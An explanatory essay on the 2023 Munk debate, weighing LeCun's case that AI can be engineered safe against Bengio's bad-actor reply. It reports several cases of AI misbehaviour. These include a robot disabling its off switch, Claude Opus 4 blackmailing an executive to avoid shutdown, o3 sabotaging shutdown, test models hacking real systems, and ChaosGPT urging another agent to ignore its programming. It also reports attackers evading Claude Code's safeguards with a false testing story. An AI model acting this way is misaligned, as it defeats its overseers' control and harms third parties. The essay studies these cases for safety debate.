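# Bengio's bad-actor reply to LeCun's argument that AI can be designed to be safe

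## LeCun's argument that AI can be designed to be safe

At a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does not threaten human survival, because engineers can design it to be safe, as they did with jet engines. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, replied that safe designs in careful laboratories do not stop malicious or reckless people from giving powerful systems destructive or self-preserving goals. LeCun answered that well-meaning people are more numerous and better funded, and will have more powerful AI.

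The debate's resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it at Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. According to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's summary of the recording, the moderator used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under this definition, a disaster that killed 1% of people would not necessarily qualify.

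Each speaker had six minutes to open and a brief rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. At the start, 67% of the audience favoured the resolution, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers emailed ballots. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gave an early figure of 61% in favour. The organisers' final tally, which a reader quotes beneath von Wendt's post, was 64%. This is weak evidence about who argued better, because the drop was only three points and an unknown number of people voted by email.

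Mitchell and LeCun opposed the resolution for different reasons. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to worry about. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain, so he needs some reason to think this will go well.

### An engineering problem

LeCun gave his reasons in an interview that The Hub, a Canadian news site, recorded before the debate. He said AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He compared people who cannot picture safe human-level AI to people in 1930, who could not have explained how to make a turbojet safe because nobody had built one. The design argument, which has four premises, is that advanced AI poses no existential threat because its builders can and will make it safe.

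1. People build AI. It does not simply emerge, so its makers decide what it is like.
2. They will build it in steps, starting far below human intelligence, and test each step before taking the next.
3. A desire to dominate does not come with intelligence.
4. If some kind of AI proves unsafe, people will not build it.

LeCun said the idea that someone will one day turn on a machine and find it superintelligent is science fiction. But he granted that large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and underlie ChatGPT and its rivals, show "somewhat unexpected" properties once they are very large. The makers of an LLM choose its data and training method, then discover many of its properties by experiment. They have less control over the result than an engineer has over the parts of a turbine.

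LeCun's argument relies heavily on testing. In the debate, he described starting with a system about as smart as a mouse and making sure it behaves before building smarter ones. The early systems would run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps a program from reaching the outside world. Tegmark objected that repeated refinement suits weaker technologies but fails for something as powerful as superhuman intelligence. The turbojet comparison partly supports his objection, since engineers learned a lot from aircraft that crashed. LeCun's approach isn't obviously reckless, and *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a later commentary on the event, defends it as possibly the most realistic path to safety. But it depends on dangerous flaws appearing while the system is still too weak to do irreparable harm.

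LeCun used evolution to argue that intelligence does not require a drive to dominate. Humans, baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies and compete for rank, but orangutans, which are also intelligent, do not. He said machines will have such a drive only if someone builds it in. He also argued that people abandon unsafe technology, citing the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s but gave up as too dangerous. Customers will not want dangerous machines, he said, so nobody has a reason to make them "except if you have bad intentions". Bengio's reply begins from that exception.

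Bengio also remarked on stage that LeCun, by proposing solutions to the safety problem, had admitted that there was one. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, explains the confusion by analogy to a fire department. An outside observer can truthfully call fires that sweep through cities a minor problem, but the fire chief cannot think that way, because the chief's work keeps the problem minor. When LeCun called the risk negligible, he was predicting that a fairly definite design he had in mind would succeed.

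### Objective-driven AI

The design comes from LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He presented it as "objective-driven AI" a month after the debate, in an MIT talk titled *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023). The design is for an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. This agent works out the consequences of a plan before acting on it.

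A perception module first estimates the current state of the world, $s_0$. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts the state that each action will lead to:

$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

A cost module then gives every predicted state a number, high for bad states and low for good ones, and adds the numbers up. The actor changes the plan to lower the total, runs the simulation again, and repeats until it finds a plan with a low total. It carries out only the first action or two before observing the world again and replanning. Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) notes that the main novelty is that the system learns its world model. The design is attractive for safety because the system can reject a harmful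 plan without trying it.

In the MIT version the total has two parts, a task cost for the final state and guardrail costs for every state along the way:

$$F = \mathrm{Task}(s_T) + \sum_{t} \mathrm{Guardrail}(s_t)$$

A guardrail is a constraint meant to rule out harmful actions whatever the task. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and a child is playing on the floor between it and the kitchen. With invented numbers, the planner might compare these plans:

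| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight across the floor | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Go round the sofa | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay put, no coffee | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The robot goes around the sofa. Its designers only had to specify a cost for hitting people, not rules about sofas or children's games, and LeCun considers this flexibility a strength of the design.

The example also shows what the safety depends on. Guardrails here are terms in a sum, so they protect the child only if they are large enough. If a collision cost 2 instead of 100, driving straight across would total 4 and win. They also depend on the prediction: if the robot fails to notice the child, the guardrail cost comes out as zero and the straight route wins at 2. And there is a wrinkle in the 2022 paper. LeCun wrote there that the hard-wired costs must be immutable, closed to learning and to outside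 modification, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. Yet his formula for them is

$$IC(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s)$$

where a separate module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ to suit the task at hand. An immutable term with a tiny weight does very little. Anyone who wanted firm guardrails would have to fix the weights as well.

LeCun's optimism did not cover the LLMs of the day, which he told The Hub were "intrinsically unsafe". At MIT he supported this view with a calculation. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that a model never recovers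 from one. The second assumption fails for a model that checks and corrects its own work, so the calculation does not establish that LLMs are beyond control.

About his own alternative he was candid. It was a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works."

### The coffee robot of 2019

LeCun had defended the core of this idea four years earlier, in a Facebook thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that no such drive is necessary. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee and a human may switch it off. The robot's best policy in this model is to press a button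 that disables the human.

The robot in the table above shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off before it sets out, in which case there is no coffee and the cost is 50. The expected cost of going round the sofa rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5. If the robot can first disable its off switch at a cost of 1, the total is 1 + 5 = 6, so it disables the switch. Staying switched on has become an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps it achieve another goal.

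LeCun said he understood this perfectly well. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. He thought Russell's worry was a bit like warning that cars without brakes will kill people. In the example, a guardrail that adds a penalty of 100 for tampering with the switch raises the tampering plan's total penalty to 106, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Russell is right about the objective he specified, but changing the objective changes the result, as LeCun argued.

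The real disagreement between LeCun and his critics was over whether designers can find the right terms for an AI's objective. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, gave up maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable. He said nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, so designers must be able to update objectives and must do so when trouble appears. He denied that there was a high risk of accidentally building a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

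This is a reasonable answer for Facebook's ranking system, which could not resist being changed. But an agent that plans ahead has the same reason to prevent a change to its objective as to prevent being switched off, because either would interfere with its current goal. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, where safety depends on the basic costs being immutable. Perhaps engineers could hold those costs fixed while the system runs and revise them between versions, but they would still need a system that doesn't resist the revision.

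Bengio, who was moderating informally, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not, given the stakes. He also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system, a worry he later raised again in Toronto.

### Byrnes's objection

The most detailed criticism of the design appeared shortly before the debate. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that such an architecture might lead to powerful AI. He argues that nobody knows what to put in the cost module. (Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.)

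Byrnes argues that the costs LeCun suggested, including hunger, pain and curiosity, each give an agent a reason to seek power. For example, a robot that must avoid running out of charge, and predicts that its owners may decline to recharge it, does better if it can secure its own supply. Byrnes says removing those three costs would not be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and because useful goals such as inventing a better solar cell create the same incentive.

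For the other part, kindness, LeCun proposed that the agent should find human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant, but he didn't say how to compute either. Byrnes tried to fill the gap. People could label video frames by how happy the humans in them look, and engineers could train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the cost module. The network will be accurate on scenes like those in its training data. But a planner searches an enormous number of possible futures for the best score, and some of the best scores will come from futures that the network scores wrongly. Byrnes's example is an agent that keeps people strapped to beds on heroin while they thank it. The critic, the module that learns to estimate future costs, can go wrong in the same way on plans unlike anything in its experience. The planner is in effect selecting inputs that fool its own guardrails, and machine learning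 has no general method for making networks reliable against such inputs.

Several readers tried to fix the design. One pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's internal representations rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease one of the two problems, but people would then have to label representations they cannot read, and these would keep changing as the system learned while the cost module stayed fixed. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the representations into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that human understanding could keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes further changes to the architecture. These are all research ideas, and none is a cost function that anyone has shown to work.

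LeCun came closest to an answer in his MIT talk, two months after Byrnes's post. He said the way to solve alignment is trial and error in sandboxed systems, and he compared designing objectives for machines to making laws. But he also listed learning the cost modules and "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" as unsolved problems, and the second is very close to Byrnes's complaint. Byrnes had already considered an obvious remedy, penalising any plan that strays far from familiar situations, and argued that the simple versions would also stop the agent from inventing anything new. So the two men are closer on the technical point than their public positions suggest. LeCun treats these problems as ordinary remaining work, while Byrnes thinks researchers should solve them before going any further.

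### LeCun's forecast and the test incidents of 2026

LeCun has held to this position since. In early 2025, at the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session, he predicted a new paradigm within three to five years and said that LLMs could not understand the physical world, keep a persistent memory, reason, or plan complex actions. *AMI not AGI?* (2025) quotes him telling an interviewer that May that merely scaling up LLMs would never reach human-level AI. He left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models at AMI Labs, a start-up with $1.03 billion in funding. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), research from his circle in May 2026 supported the training target he favours, in which a model predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail, but also showed that current world models remain brittle. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT*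 (2026) reported that he was still calling LLMs a dead end in July.

His most testable claim is going badly. He bet in June 2023 that LLMs of the ChatGPT type would disappear within five years, in favour of systems that are easier to control and can reason and plan. The deadline is June 2028. In December 2026 the strongest public systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, are still LLMs, with a great deal of further training in reasoning and in acting as agents. LeCun's MIT slides had put reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things LLMs are not good for. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

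LeCun says that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe and that people do not build what proves unsafe. Yet companies have spent three and a half years building ever more capable LLMs. Either he was wrong about their safety, or the market discards unsafe designs less reliably than he supposed. He can still reply that LLMs will never be capable enough to threaten humanity, but that reply depends on the limits of LLMs and no longer on good engineering.

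Incidents in 2026 also provided evidence about testing in steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) describes a similar case at LeCun's former employer.

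LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026). His wider view is reported in the headline of *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He has a fair case. The connection was the kind of human mistake engineers know how to fix, the developers discovered and disclosed it, and nothing irreversible happened. The models were also LLMs, with no built-in guardrail costs, so he can argue that the incidents involved the wrong kind of AI and don't count against his own design.

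Still, LeCun's method also uses sandboxes. An objective-driven system would need one at every stage from mouse-level intelligence upward, and the people setting it up would be like those who misconfigured the sandboxes described above. The same error would also affect the system's guardrails, because it computes their cost from its estimate of the state it is in. An agent that mistook a real company's network for a simulated one would predict no harm, so its guardrails would assign no cost to the break-in, just as the coffee robot drives across the floor when it has not detected the child.

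## Bengio's reply that others can build or instruct dangerous AI

LeCun had claimed that nobody has a reason to build dangerous machines except people with bad intentions. Bengio thought this exception was the main danger. He told The Hub before the debate that once AI is smarter than people and easy to get hold of, it is "almost certain" that someone will instruct it in a way that could cause a major catastrophe. Some will do so out of malice, and others because they misunderstand what they are using. He did not consider GPT-4, the model behind the best version of ChatGPT at the time, dangerous by itself.

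He made the same case on stage, according to Video Highlight, warning in his opening statement that if the recipe for highly intelligent machines or the parameters of a finished one became available, someone could use it to defeat cybersecurity or manipulate people over the internet. Machines might also develop a goal of preserving themselves, and humans could then lose control of their own future. Global News quotes him predicting that there will be "people who act in strange ways" and do very harmful things.

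This is a better argument than Bengio's remark that LeCun had admitted a problem by proposing safety solutions. LeCun could accept that remark without changing his position, since he never denied that safety takes work. The bad-actor reply is that AI would still be dangerous even if that work succeeded. Tegmark, who debated alongside Bengio, gave The Hub the example of a mass shooter who owns a superintelligent machine that always obeys its owner. "So that's not the AI being unaligned; it's the human being unaligned," he said.

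Even Mitchell, who argued on LeCun's side, told The Hub that the bad-actor scenario was the only plausible one, though she doubted that AI would give bad actors a new way to destroy humanity. On stage, she argued that terrorists could carry out a devastating attack without AI, because information on making weapons is already online.

### The argument step by step

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, set out his case on 24 June 2023, two days after the debate. The FAQ is a dialogue with an imagined sceptic, some of whose lines are very close to LeCun's. Its argument about bad actors has five steps:

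1. Someone discovers how to build AI that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks, and the method becomes known.
2. Many people can afford to use it.
3. They can give it goals in plain language, without knowing how to program.
4. At least one of them gives it a destructive or careless goal.
5. Society's defences fail to stop what follows.

Bengio supports the second and third steps by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Few people can obtain nuclear material or the equipment to turn it into a bomb, and governments control the finished weapons tightly, but anyone can download software or pay to use a model over the internet. He answers Mitchell's point about terrorists in the same way, arguing that a technology becomes more dangerous when it is powerful, can act by itself and is available to many people.

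The fourth step depends on numbers. If each of *N* users has a small chance *p* of giving a destructive order, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one such order is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If *p* is one in a million, the chance that at least one user gives the order is 63% with a million users and 99.995% with ten million. So the fact that most people are decent does little to prevent the order from being given. It matters only if decent people can stop the order from succeeding, which is the fifth step.

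Someone could cause disaster by giving an AI either a destructive goal or a careless one. In the first case, the person explicitly orders the AI to destroy humanity or a large part of it. Bengio called this the simplest scenario to understand in a May 2023 essay on how rogue AIs may arise. He listed anger at injustice, hatred, religious cults and psychotic episodes among the possible motives. People with such motives have always existed, but they are rare and seldom have the means to threaten everyone. Bengio fears that AI will give them those means.

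People might build dangerous AI recklessly, without wanting a catastrophe. Someone might give a machine a survival goal directly, perhaps by trying to make it resemble a human being. Self-preservation might also arise as an instrumental goal, as in the example of the coffee robot that disables its off switch. Bengio told The Hub that an agent trying to survive may need to control its surroundings, including the people in them. In his essay, he writes that armies preparing for cyberwar and companies fighting for market share have a motive to build systems too autonomous for them to control safely.

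Mitchell objected on stage to one version of this, in which someone asks an AI to fix the climate and it wipes out the people causing the problem. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than humans in every respect that still lacks common sense about what they want. Bengio answers in the FAQ that a machine may understand what people want without doing it. In any case, her objection applies only to reckless use, since a machine that understood exactly what a murderer wanted would be useful to him.

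### Why a safe design does not stop it

In the FAQ's eighth answer, Bengio is "quite confident" that people could build a superhuman oracle, a kind of safe AI that answers questions but has no goals and takes no actions. But someone could then write a wrapper, a program that repeatedly asks the oracle what to do next to reach some goal and carries out its answers. Together, the oracle and the wrapper are an agent, even though the oracle has not changed. Bengio concludes that knowing how to build a safe AI is not enough, because society must also keep people from ignoring the safe method.

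Bengio's reply also applies to his own proposal. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed non-agentic systems designed to understand the world, and suggested using them as monitors and guardrails for AI agents. Such a system might help a careful laboratory control its agents, but it would not protect against someone who removed the monitor or turned the system itself into an agent.

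LeCun's objective-driven AI is already an agent, so it needs no wrapper. Its weakness is that someone can replace its objective. Suppose someone obtains the coffee robot's software and deletes the guardrail cost of 100 for hitting a child. Driving straight across the floor now has a cost of 2 and going round the sofa has a cost of 5, so the robot drives straight across. Its perception, world model and planner still work as well as before.

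Bengio defends the assumption behind this example in the FAQ's tenth answer. The imagined sceptic suggests that intelligence and goals may be inseparable, so nobody could give a machine a goal that contradicts its basic instruction not to harm people. Bengio replies that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, for example to make one focus entirely on winning at Go. He adds that people also take on new goals, as when they join a company, and that someone might impose a goal such as military victory, in which avoiding harm to humans is not the overriding concern.

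Bengio does not spell out one limit of this reply, which is that a person needs access to the system's internals to delete a guardrail. Someone who can only type requests to LeCun's robot could not do it, and if the design worked, the robot would refuse that person's harmful requests. By contrast, people found wordings that got around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. A working version of LeCun's design might therefore shrink the group of people who could misuse it from anyone who can type a request to those who can modify, steal or rebuild the system. That would be a large improvement, but the group would still include governments, criminal organisations and, if developers publish the system, anyone with enough computing power to run it.

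LeCun also assumed that people will not build AI if it proves unsafe. The FAQ's fourteenth answer addresses almost exactly this claim. Bengio writes that people may be greedy, malicious or badly mistaken, or may fail to notice that what they are building is unsafe. His example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which scientists carried out despite uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The example shows that capable people without malicious intent can act recklessly under wartime pressure, even in a careful laboratory.

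In the thirteenth answer, Bengio responds to LeCun's claim that machines will have no drive to dominate unless someone builds one in. He asks how anyone can be sure that nobody will program a machine with a survival goal once the recipe exists. LeCun's orangutan example doesn't answer this question, because Bengio's argument requires only one person to add such a drive on purpose.

### ChaosGPT

Someone had already tried the malicious route, apparently as a joke. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a wrapper of the kind Bengio described, on 30 March 2023. It sends an LLM a goal and prompts it for a plan and a first step. It then carries out that step, such as searching the web or saving a file, adds the result to its notes, and prompts the model for the next step.

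Within a week, a user set up a modified version called ChaosGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, through OpenAI's ordinary paid service. The user described its character as "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative" and gave it five goals: destroying humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos, manipulating people and becoming immortal. The last is a self-preservation goal, so ChaosGPT received both kinds of instruction that Bengio worries about. The user also switched on a "continuous" mode, in which the program keeps running until it finishes its task.

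Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It also started a second GPT-3.5 agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT generated messages telling the second agent to ignore its programming, and when these failed it went back to Google. At the time of the report, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. Know Your Meme dates the first tweet to 5 April 2023.

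The project failed because the model was weak and had no access to anything dangerous. The program could not recruit a copy of its own model and was not going to acquire a nuclear weapon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* notes that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes.

In his fifth answer, Bengio uses ChaosGPT to show that a person could simply instruct an AI to destroy humanity, though he grants that it was a joke and that AI could not yet do much harm. ChaosGPT is good evidence for this modest point, because it took less than a week for someone to give the order in plain English, using free software and a commercial model. The second agent refused to research weapons even though it ran on the same model that was writing the plans, which suggests that the model's safety training depended heavily on how the request was framed.

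ChaosGPT does not show that anyone would give the same order to a machine able to carry it out. People who gave it to a harmless program as a joke might well not give it to one that worked. And since ChaosGPT never came close to obtaining a real weapon, its failure is no evidence that society's defences would hold against a more capable program.

### Espionage, blackmail and shutdown tests

Better evidence that people give AI harmful goals came in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It described how a group, which Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The operators split the attack into small tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated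 that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though the model sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

This supports Bengio on an important point, because the attackers did not need to build a dangerous AI. They used a false story to get around the safeguards on a careful company's product. But they were spying for a state, and a state that steals secrets expects the world to continue. The case is therefore weak evidence about how many people would seek a catastrophe for its own sake.

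The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret. In a blog post quoted on a World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio lists self-preservation, deception and hacking among the dangerous behaviours of today's frontier models. Two experiments from 2025 illustrate the evidence for such claims.

Lynch and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The main criticism is that the scenario was artificial, because the researchers planted the compromising emails and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. They acknowledged this and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use. When they asked Claude to consider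 first whether it was in a test, it tried blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. So tests that a model recognises may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and here they made Claude look safer than it was.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test. It asked models to solve a series of math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), argued that the model had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they stated clearly that the shutdown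 took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Their result supports LeCun, since a better-specified objective fixed the problem, as he had said it would for the coffee robot. But recklessness is still a risk, because if clear instructions make the difference, safety depends on every user writing them, and Bengio worries about the users who don't. The 2026 break-ins during security tests were similarly careless, since nobody there wanted to attack a real company.

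### Bengio's risk formula

The FAQ also turns the argument into a calculation. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities, each on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

- $P_A$ is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- $P_B$ is the probability, given A, that someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something whose success would be catastrophic.
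- $P_C$ is the probability, given A, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong self-preservation goal.
- $P_D$ is the probability, given A and at least one of B and C, that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then

$$P_A \times \bigl(1 - (1 - P_B)(1 - P_C)\bigr) \times (1 - P_D)$$

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. It comes from multiplying the chances that each does not happen and subtracting the result from 1. With invented values, the formula gives:

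| $P_A$ | $P_B$ | $P_C$ | $P_D$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.875% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.75% |

Setting $P_C$ to zero represents a perfect safe design that everyone uses. This removes a third of the risk in the first pair of rows, but hardly any in the second pair, where malicious use is almost certain, as Bengio believes. Even these reductions overstate the benefit of safe design, because C includes people who deliberately give a machine a survival goal, and they can choose not to use the safe design.

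Bengio gives no values of his own. In a comment beneath *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, he explained that a range of 10 to 50% that circulated after the debate was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not his estimate of existential risk. The range came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety, so it is weak evidence for any value of $P_A$.

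The formula treats B and C as independent once A has happened, but they probably are not, because letting anyone use superhuman AI without supervision makes both malicious and careless use more likely. If B and C always occurred together, the risk in the first row would be 2.5%, and a perfect safe design would not reduce it as long as B remained possible. If they never occurred together, the risk would be 5%. Assuming independence gives a figure halfway between the two.

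A second simplification is that $P_D$ is the same whether the threat is a murderer's obedient machine or one that resists its owner. $P_D$ also stays fixed when $P_C$ falls, although Bengio says that safe AI could help defend against rogue AI. A well-designed AI could therefore lower the risk by more than the table shows, by refusing some malicious orders (which lowers $P_B$) and by strengthening the defence.

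The 3.75% result also covers more than existential risk in the sense the debate used. Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, along with events that kill a large fraction of humanity. Many such disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild, so a reader who accepts 3.75% would still need to estimate what share of those catastrophes would be permanent.

The formula is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. In the first row, raising $P_D$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the risk from 3.75% to 0.375%, a far larger reduction than perfecting the design would give. LeCun's best answer to Bengio was therefore to argue that the defence would win.

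## LeCun's answer that defenders will have stronger AI

In an interview for The Hub before the debate, LeCun told the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, that misuse of AI was a legitimate concern, as misuse of tools had been since some ancestor of humans first picked up a piece of bone. He said people had had countermeasures for just as long. He argued that defenders would have the stronger AI because well-meaning people far outnumber bad actors and have more money. On stage, according to Video Highlight, he added that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but that there is no reason to think they always will with AI. He expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other's advances.

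In Bengio's risk formula, this answer means that $P_D$, the chance that existing defences prevent a catastrophe, is close to 1. Defenders' numbers and money make that more likely but don't guarantee it, because defenders must also turn the money into better AI and deploy it before an attack. Some attackers are also well funded. For example, Anthropic believed that a state sponsored the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign.

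### Removing harmful content

LeCun took his example from social networks, his employer's business. He told The Hub that they make massive use of AI to take down terrorist propaganda, hate speech and violent content, and that in this area "AI is the solution, it's not the problem". He had been more reserved in May 2018, when he called AI "part of the answer, but only part", according to Bloomberg's *AI 'Part of the Answer' to Fake News, Facebook Scientist Says* (2018). Three years later, Facebook said its AI helped find 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user flagged it, along with 99.5% of the graphic violence and 99.8% of the terrorist content, Fortune (2021) reported.

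These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out posts that nobody caught. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls this kind of figure the proactive rate, which is the share of the posts the company acted against that it found before anyone reported them. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 30, of which its AI found 29 before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, although 970 of the posts are still up.

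The real numbers may have been close to this. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Facebook removed only "a low-single-digit percentage" of posts that broke its rules. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* reports Facebook's reply that its technology had halved the prevalence of hate speech. Both claims could be true, because prevalence is an estimate of how often people see such content, and a network can show a post to fewer people without removing it.

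Meta's recent figures don't show what share of harmful posts its AI catches. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of the company's actions against content on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in mid-2026. LLMs helped reduce the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year, while the prevalence of violent content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events. Bad actors use AI too. In three months, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for apps that make fake nude images of real people.

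Meta has also chosen to use its defences less. After a policy change in January 2025, it looked proactively only for violations of its most serious rules, and it removed far fewer hateful posts from Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The company wanted to make fewer moderation mistakes, and by August it had cut them by more than 75% in the United States, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes research that found this increase, but Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025. Either way, a company with far more money than the people posting threats decided to do less about them. LeCun's argument doesn't address whether defenders will choose to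 use the resources they have.

### When one success is enough

Content moderation can fail often and still be useful, because a missed post usually does limited harm and moderators can remove it later. Similarly, people have historically developed countermeasures to new weapons after learning from the first attacks what to guard against, but this works only if people survive those attacks.

If a defence stops each attempt with probability *q*, and there are *n* independent attempts, it stops them all with probability $q^n$. A defence that works 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of stopping all of a thousand attempts. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but against a thousand attempts to destroy humanity it would leave a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

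Mitchell's answer to this did not depend on good AI. She told The Hub that society's institutions and technologies form layers of complexity, and that a plot to destroy humanity would have to get through all of them. Layers are very effective. If an attack must pass five independent barriers, such as getting materials, acquiring skills and avoiding the police, and each barrier stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The total risk from a thousand attempts is then about 1%.

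The same arithmetic works against her other claim, that AI adds little to what attackers can already do. If AI helps attackers a little with each barrier, so that each stops 80% of attempts instead of 90%, an attempt is 32 times as likely to succeed. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds rises from 1% to 27%. The barriers also may not be independent, since one capable system could help with all of them. Bengio notes in his FAQ that society developed its protections against humans, and that nobody knows how well they would hold against a stronger intelligence. Mitchell thought such an intelligence was too far off to worry about. Byrnes replies in *Munk AI debate* that nobody should be 99% sure that any given ability is more than thirty years away.

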